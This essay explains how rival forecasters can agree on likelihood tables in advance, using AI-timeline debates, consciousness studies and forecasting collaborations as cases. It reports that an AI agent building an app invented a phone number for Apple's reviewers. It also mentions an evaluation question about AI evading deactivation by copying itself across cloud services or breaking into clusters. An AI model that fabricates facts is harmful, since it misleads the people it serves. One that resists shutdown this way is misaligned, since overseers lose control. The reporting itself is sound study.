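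Anna and Ben agree on what would follow in either case. If search can't beat the test, the likelihoods under long timelines are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. If it can, they are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Anna is 80% sure that it can't, and Ben is 80% sure that it can. They then let an older model generate thousands of answers to some sample puzzles. It solves more than Anna expected and fewer than Ben expected, and both settle on 50%. That gives them a single table:

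| Outcome | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pass | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 77% |
| Costly pass | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 46% |
| No pass | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 29% |

For someone who starts at 50%, the three outcomes have overall chances of 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%. The three forecasts, weighted by those chances, average to 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

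A costly pass lowers a forecast of 50% by only four points, while a cheap pass raises it by 27 and a failure lowers it by 21. People would argue most about the costly pass, but if the two sides had seen this table first, they might have focused on the other two outcomes.

A nearly neutral outcome can still combine two informative ones, however. Anna and Ben could split the costly pass by price without changing its totals of 0.30 and 0.35:

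| Cost per task | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 times a person's price | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 67% |
| More than 100 times | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 29% |

The two sides would have to make the split before the release, because afterwards each could choose the split that favoured it. Neuroscientists choose experiments on the same principle. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) describes a review of methods for finding images or sounds that rival models of the brain make different predictions about, since all the models do about equally well on many ordinary ones.

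### What the agreement achieves

If Anna starts at 80% and Ben at 10%, the agreed table gives these forecasts:

| | Before | Cheap pass | Costly pass | No pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 93% | 77% | 62% |
| Ben | 10% | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Because Anna and Ben share the same likelihoods, they move in the same direction, and their *log-odds* (the logarithms of their odds) shift by the same amount. With natural logarithms, a cheap pass adds 1.20, a costly pass subtracts 0.15 and no pass subtracts 0.92. After a cheap pass, Anna goes from 1.39 to 2.59 and Ben goes from −2.20 to −0.99, so they are still 3.58 apart.

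They can agree on the likelihoods and still make different forecasts, and the table can still be wrong. If both overlook the possibility that the puzzles have leaked into training data, they will make the same mistake.

Other readers can use the table without knowing what Anna or Ben believes. A reader who starts at 30% would move to 59% after a cheap pass, 27% after a costly pass and 15% after no pass. Separating likelihoods from priors is an old idea in Bayesian statistics. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, treated probability as a measure of the opinions of ideally consistent people, who can have different priors but will agree on the likelihoods if they accept the same statistical model. People can therefore share their likelihoods without revealing their priors, which might suit an AI company employee who would rather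 not publish a timeline.

People can agree on likelihoods most easily when they all accept the model that produces them, as with coin tosses or a well-studied blood test. There is no accepted model for AI timelines, and a likelihood for a test score depends on many personal judgements about the benchmark, the company and the technology. Anna and Ben agreed on their likelihoods only after they had found the judgement on which they differed.

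A public likelihood must also refer to everything people observed. Edwards and colleagues point out that, under the likelihood principle, the rule for when to stop collecting data doesn't affect what the data mean. A company may therefore keep trying until its model passes, as long as it reports every attempt. Suppose each independent attempt has a 20% chance of passing under short timelines and a 10% chance under long ones:

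| What the company reports | Ratio |
|---|---|
| One attempt, which passed | 2 |
| Nine failures, then a pass | 0.69 |
| At least one pass in ten attempts | 1.37 |

All three reports could lead to the same headline. If the company mentions only the pass, readers can't tell which ratio to use.

### Bayesian adversarial collaboration

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose a method for comparing scientific theories that works much like this table. They think adversarial collaboration has made little progress in neuroscience because researchers have focused too much on falsifying theories. Few experiments can refute a theory outright, but many can make it somewhat more or less probable. They suggest calculating how probable each theory made the observed data, comparing the results, and adding up the evidence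 over many studies.

The method rewards precise predictions. Chis-Ciure reports that Corcoran and his co-authors describe these as riskier bets that earn more evidence when they succeed. Suppose Ben avoided committing himself by giving each outcome a likelihood of one third under long timelines. The ratios would be 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. A cheap pass would count against him much less than under the agreed table, where its ratio is 3.33. But if no system passed, the result would favour long timelines by only 1.67 to 1, instead of 2.5 to 1.

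One project is already applying the method to three theories of consciousness. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have people judge distances, areas and motion near the blind spot, a small patch of each eye's visual field where the eye detects no light. Integrated information theory predicts that space will seem smaller there. Active inference predicts no change on average, and neurorepresentationalism predicts either no change or a modest decrease. A published table lists the theorists' confidence in each prediction (low, medium or high) and a short reason for it. The researchers will turn these predictions into statistical models, each with its own range of expected effects, and calculate the probability of the data under each one.

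A companion protocol from the same project, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), advises against declaring an overall winner until the results of all the experiments have been combined. Each experiment tests one theory more directly than the others, which need extra assumptions to predict its result. AI benchmarks have the same problem. A mathematics test mainly challenges people who thought AI couldn't reason, while a test of office work mainly challenges people who expected reasoning to carry over quickly, so a fair comparison would need likelihood tables for both tests.

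Anna and Ben mostly have to estimate their likelihoods by judgement, whereas the consciousness researchers can derive theirs from models of perception. Forecasting simulations like the AI Futures Project's could provide some of these likelihoods, but Ben would first have to accept the simulation.

### When no single table is acceptable

Anna and Ben were lucky that an inexpensive experiment brought them to the same 50%. If they had split the difference just to be polite, neither would have had much reason to follow the table afterwards. When two people really disagree, they have three reasonable options.

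The two sides can test the disputed assumption first. If a thorough study shows that search can't beat the test, both will use a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a costly pass. If it shows that search can, both will use 0.6. This is the best option when there is time, because the answer also helps them interpret later results on the same test.

The two sides can bet on the outcome. If both start at 50% and use their original figures, Anna gives a costly pass a 28% chance and Ben gives it 37%. Ben could buy a ticket from Anna for 33 cents that pays $1 if a costly pass occurs, and both would expect to profit. They can bet without agreeing on what the outcome means, so a bet is easy to arrange but limited in what it can settle. Under the agreed table, Anna, starting at 80%, would give a cheap pass a 43% chance, and Ben, starting at 10%, would give it 18.5%. They could bet on that too, even though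 they would agree on what it meant. The discussion under *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* includes a warning that people looking for bets may examine only the parts of a disagreement that are easy to bet on.

Or they can record both tables and score them later. If a costly pass occurs, the result favours Ben's figures by about 1.3 to 1, because he gave it a 37% chance and Anna gave it 28%. That is weak evidence, but ten independent results with the same advantage would favour his figures by about 16 to 1.

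After 2030, they can score the tables more directly by using only the likelihoods for the hypothesis that turned out to be true. If no expert-level AI exists by then, Ben will score better on a costly pass, because he gave it 0.44 and Anna gave it 0.26. If it does exist, they will tie, because both gave a costly pass 0.30 under short timelines. In that case, they will have disagreed only about what would happen if timelines weren't short, and no record of past results could show directly who was right.

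### Objections to agreeing in advance

Releases often produce results that people wouldn't have thought to list. Chis-Ciure recommends a residual category for inconclusive data, failed measurements and anything else that fits no other category. Anna and Ben could give it a 10% likelihood under both hypotheses and reduce their other figures by a tenth, which would leave the other ratios unchanged. A result in this category would have a ratio of 1 until somebody argued for a different one, and everyone would know that the argument came after the result. Abbatecola and colleagues make a similar allowance for the possibility that people might perceive the space near the blind spot as larger, which none of the three theories predicts. If most AI results ended up in the residual category, though, the tables would be useless and people should stop writing them.

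A more basic worry is that "short timelines" and "long timelines" are too vague to have likelihoods at all. Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that even the consciousness theories predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Fixing the date and the standard for expert-level AI helps, but each hypothesis still covers many possible futures.

A range represents an uncertain likelihood better than a single figure. Suppose Ben puts the likelihood of a cheap pass under long timelines between 0.10 and 0.20, and that of a costly pass between 0.25 and 0.45. If the likelihoods under short timelines are 0.50 and 0.30, the short-to-long ratio for a cheap pass is between 2.5 and 5, so a cheap pass should move him toward short timelines. For a costly pass, the ratio is between 0.67 and 1.2, so he can't yet say which way he should move. It is better for him to discover that before the release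 than to choose a direction afterwards.

A good table can mislead when results aren't independent. If the same model cheaply passes two similar tests, multiplying 3.33 by itself gives a combined ratio of 11 and takes a 50% forecast to 92%. But a model that passed the first test was already likely to pass the second. If the second pass had a likelihood of 0.90 under short timelines and 0.75 under long ones, its ratio would be only 1.2, the combined ratio would be 4, and the forecast would reach 80%. Two sides that expect several related results should therefore write a new table after each one. They should also revise a table if important news arrives before the outcome. Abbatecola and colleagues' project allows agreed amendments and records the date of each.

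People may also reject a table they had agreed to once they see a result they dislike. The website Edge introduces the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* with his remark "People don't change their minds," though he hoped the method would be part of his scientific legacy. About 34% of the researchers Isch and colleagues questioned about such collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, and none thought the results favoured the opponent's view over their own. Nearly all of them came from projects that had produced a paper, so beliefs may shift even less often across all such projects. But many of these studies had mixed results, and one arbiter of several collaborations thought that none so far had warranted a complete change of mind.

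A signed table makes it much harder to reverse a position unnoticed, though no procedure can force someone to believe a number. Chis-Ciure describes a "one-way evidential ratchet", in which supporters credit a success to their whole theory but blame a failure on the equipment or the method of analysis. The ratchet works only if people decide how much a result counts after they know it. Anna can still decide after a failure that the harness was at fault, and she may be right. But if the table gave a failure a ratio of 0.4, that ratio already included the possibility of a bad harness, and she needs new evidence to discount the failure further. The two sides can also list in advance the discoveries that would void the table, such as proof that the tasks had leaked.

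*Methodological issues in consciousness research* also argues that scientists normally revise their theories after a bad result, so an expensive test agreed in advance may not eliminate any of them. This is less of a problem for likelihood tables than for tests that aim to refute a theory, because after a failure Anna only has to lower her probability of short timelines from 80% to 62%.

Some people think probabilities hide the real argument, because two sides can argue over whether a likelihood is 0.30 or 0.35 and never discuss how AI research works. This is a fair criticism of a table that contains only numbers. Mayo (2025), in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, argues similarly that disputes over statistics need more diagnosis of why people disagree and fewer rounds of reply. But Anna and Ben discovered their disagreement about search only by comparing their likelihoods for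 a costly pass, which were 0.26 and 0.44. In conversation, both might have called such a result "fairly likely". The consciousness researchers printed a reason beside each prediction, a practice worth copying because later readers can then check whether both the reason and the number held up.

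## What happened when opposing camps tried to agree on tests

Real opponents have had much more trouble than Anna and Ben did in finding an outcome that they would interpret differently. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. The attendees included Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*; Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*; and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They tried to find near-term disagreements that people held strongly. According to the joint statement published in Asterisk, they failed, which surprised all of them.

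### Why agreeing about the near future was a problem

If two views both give an event a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whether the event happens (90% / 90%) or not (10% / 10%). The result therefore gives an onlooker no reason to favor one view over the other, even if it surprises everyone.

The two camps expected similar things because they disagree mainly about what happens later. The *AI 2027* authors accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until *strong AGI* exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems will soon start improving themselves. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects this loop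 of self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years, calls it the key point of disagreement, and objects that the other side treats it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they don't share their critics' view of what the cruxes are.

The joint statement came out in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. Its authors thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on all three versions of ARC-AGI. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

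Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. The heading on benchmarks describes saturation as likely, but the detailed prediction below it is only that saturation is possible, which no result could contradict. The word "probably" hides a larger disagreement. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI wouldn't arrive before 2029, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. Suppose the first group gave strong AGI before 2029 a 40% chance and the second gave it 2%. Both would say "probably not", yet its arrival by then would favour the first forecast by 20 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by about 1.6 to 1. The participants might have found this disagreement by comparing probabilities.

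They also disagreed about something a forecasting tournament could test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, sees no reason to think humans are already near the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so the human score would rise as AI improved. A fair contest would have to specify in advance which tools the human teams could use.

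### Whether the 2026 proofs broke a shared prediction

The statement also predicted that in early 2029, AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Ten months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The prediction has more than two years left, and it will probably fail on any reading that would have seemed natural in 2025. A strict reader could say that it still stands, because mathematics isn't an experimental science, OpenAI's staff chose the problem and shared ideas between groups of agents, and the agents extended a method that two mathematicians had developed. But few human scientists work independently by that standard either.

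The view that made such a discovery less likely should lose more credibility. Neither camp published a figure, but Narayanan and Kapoor were probably more doubtful. If they would have given it a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and *AI 2027* would have given it 25%, the proof favours *AI 2027* by 2.5 to 1.

That may overstate the difference, because both camps had tied scientific discovery to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the prediction because they thought strong AGI was far off. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted it because their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Then the discovery came from systems that still couldn't do a video editor's job. This mainly undermined an assumption both camps shared, that AI would need broad human-level ability before it could make important discoveries. If both views made a discovery without that ability unlikely, the ratio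 between them should be closer to 1.

A month before the proof, Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a more specific position in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology. They expected quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, but doubted that this would lead to explosive progress overall. A proof that a computer can check fits that expectation, and because they published it before the proof, it was not hindsight. The proof fits less well with the statement they had signed in November, which made no exception for discoveries that are easy to verify.

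In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their *AI 2027* scenario with events. They estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of grouping them by category first, would have given 75% in February too. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

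Publishing a score like this is good practice, but the score doesn't show which camp is right. A reader who expected hardly any of these advances would see 65% of a very fast forecast as a striking success, while one who expected a steady trend might see it as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor could have supplied a forecast to compare it with, but they consider this kind of scenario forecasting meaningful only within the other side's worldview. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they say it will look pretty much like 2025.

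### What became of the promised metrics

At the end of the joint statement, its authors said they were already working together on metrics that would show which of the two futures was coming. The nearest thing to appear so far is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduce it in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* as a project by 17 researchers to test AI on long, messy real-world tasks. Its members hold a range of views about AI's future, but none of them co-wrote *AI 2027*, so it isn't the joint effort that the statement described.

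In the first experiment, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, but it forgot where it had stored some login details and made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A person had to step in after one of these errors.

The second experiment is much closer to the dispute about self-improvement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents couldn't find the answers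 online, and the reviewers knew the subject far better than most conference referees would.

Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started again. When their own AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats. One agent declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents left more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

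Two-thirds of the people the team surveyed said that the software around the model might explain a failed run. The team therefore repeated one of the two experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own Codex software. This agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. The rerun makes the software a less convincing explanation, though the team had put less work into tuning the Codex setup.

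Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and that there were only two papers. Some co-authors blamed the agents' lack of creativity for what went wrong, while others thought the agents had reasoned badly or become locked into an early belief. AI as Normal Technology invites "adversarial collaborators" to join the core team for future tests.

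An adversary could have added a prediction from the other side, which openness alone can't provide. Someone whose median for strong AGI was 2030 might well have expected agents to fail at open-ended research in the summer of 2026, in which case the failure is weak evidence about who is right. The adversary could also have insisted on stronger models. Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its best available model, Fable 5, to do frontier AI research, so the team couldn't use it for a fair test. The Navier–Stokes agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The rejected papers and the proof therefore came from different generations of AI as well as different kinds of work, so the contrast shouldn't be attributed solely to whether the problems were open-ended or checkable. The team plans to repeat the test regularly, which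 should help to separate the effect of the model from that of the type of work.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

The most thorough attempt to find agreed tests concerned a different question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a collaboration in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who were sceptical. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, referred by the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

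| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The groups moved slightly towards each other, but many participants didn't attribute the shift to the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

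Participants also proposed questions, most of which would have answers by 2030, and the institute scored them in two ways. One score measures how much the answer should be expected to change one person's forecast. In the institute's example, a concerned participant starts with a 25% forecast of an AI catastrophe and gives a "yes" a 20% chance. A "yes" would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The "yes" would cut the odds of catastrophe to about a fifth of what they were, but it is unlikely, and the "no" changes little. So a question like this is only about 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least this informative for them.

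The other score measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. The best question on this measure, called "ARC Evals" after the evaluation group now known as METR, asked about tests of whether AI systems can operate autonomously. For the median pair of participants, it would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Even this question was ambiguous. One criterion was that the AI could avoid deactivation "in the wild", and a reader pointed out that this could mean paying for spare copies of itself on several cloud services or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is far harder.

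The disappointing 5% has a mathematical explanation. Suppose two people agree on how probable each answer to a question is. Each person's expected forecast after learning the answer must equal their current forecast (conservation of expected evidence), so the expected difference between their forecasts must also equal the current difference. One answer may bring them closer, but the other must then drive them apart by enough to compensate on average. If an answer would make them swap places, the expected gap is even larger. A question can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only if the two people disagree beforehand about how probable each answer is.

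Anna and Ben's first test meets this condition. Anna, at 80%, gave a pass a 52% chance, and Ben, at 10%, gave it 24%. A pass would leave them 67 points apart and a fail 61. Weighting these gaps by the average of their two chances of a pass, 38%, gives an expected gap of about 64 points, down from 70. Tests could do less to bring the institute's two groups together, because different expectations about the years before 2030 explained little of their disagreement. The CSET workshop had the same problem. Its participants were looking for events that would bring them together, but they agreed about how likely most of those events were.

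The sceptics and the concerned group differed much more about the longer run. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, whether it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Only the first is about timelines, so a person could have short timelines and still side with the sceptics. The gap almost closed when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, with median forecasts of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

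Most of the questions won't resolve until 2030, so it is too early to say which group forecast the short term better. Evidence from other forecasts slightly favours the concerned group. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptics, had underestimated it more than AI experts had. But someone who was wrong about benchmark scores in 2026 could still be right about extinction by 2100, and the institute leaves open how much a good forecasting record to 2030 should count.

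### Two attempts that produced a result

A much simpler exchange in late 2021 settled more. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for a question that would be settled within a few years and on which their forecasts differed, and chose whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. An existing version of the challenge required developers to release their system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky saw that an AI could be able to win gold and still not meet this requirement, so he forecast only whether an AI would have the ability.

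In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard. Neither company had released its system beforehand, so Yudkowsky's precaution mattered. By the two men's own estimates, the result favoured Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. That is modest evidence, enough to move an undecided onlooker from 50% to 67%, and it concerns their general views of AI progress more than any particular date.

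Christiano had also written in early 2022 what he would conclude if he lost. He would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is the same factor of 2, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Those figures are consistent, since that update also implies a likelihood ratio of 2. By November 2026, he was explaining on Patel's podcast why extreme superintelligence could come soon. Much else had happened in the meantime, so the medal can't be the only reason for his view.

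In a far larger test, a group of consciousness researchers called the Cogitate Consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people to compare integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of each theory agreed on the predictions in advance, and the results were published in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronised activity at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, which they mostly did not find either. Other predictions from each theory succeeded. Leading supporters of each theory continued to hold it, and some blamed the measurements.

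The theorists had agreed on what each theory predicted, but not on how much a failed prediction should count against it. Christiano had specified this in a few sentences.

| Attempt | Did the sides disagree about the event? | Did they give probabilities? | Did they say beforehand how they would update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2025 | Rarely | Only median dates for strong AGI | Only for strong AGI within a decade |
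| Catastrophe collaboration, 2023 | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Olympiad forecasts, 2021 | Yes, by a factor of at least 2 | Yes | Christiano did |
| Cogitate | Yes | No | No |

The catastrophe collaboration used the best method and took roughly a thousand hours of work, but its questions could distinguish only slightly between the two groups' views, and most are still unresolved. The Olympiad forecast was cruder, but it was useful because the two men expected different results and the outcome was known within four years.

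### Predictions for 2027

Erdil and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027, which Patel asked for at the end of their November 2026 conversation, provide another test. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil, who thinks full automation is much further off, expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that can do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed.

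Kokotajlo was more cautious earlier in the conversation than the summary is. He said AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that a large acceleration was more likely than not to follow. If these chances were 55% and 70%, the chance of both would be 39%, and even then superintelligence might not arrive by December. Anyone scoring him in a year should use his forecast about automated research.

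That forecast would distinguish the two men's views better if it came true than if it failed. If Kokotajlo gives automated research in 2027 a 55% chance and Erdil would give it 5%, its arrival that year would favour Kokotajlo's view by 11 to 1. Its absence would favour Erdil's by only about 2 to 1 (95% / 45%), so Kokotajlo could reasonably stay fairly confident that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029.

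If Erdil's prediction that AI will learn to beat any game comes true, it may support Kokotajlo's view more than Erdil's. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, so he should find the achievement at least as likely as Erdil does. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it 90% and Erdil gives it 60%. If AI does learn to beat any game, the result will favour Kokotajlo's view by 1.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil's view by 4 to 1, even though his prediction failed.

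Both predictions still need a proper evidence statement. "Any video game" could mean every game on the site or a random sample, with or without practice, and with a standard or special harness. Automated research is harder to judge, because it would happen inside a company that might not announce it. In the Asterisk statement, Kokotajlo and his usual opponents agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that information about new capabilities should reach the public quickly. Without such disclosure, the two men could still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the event had happened.
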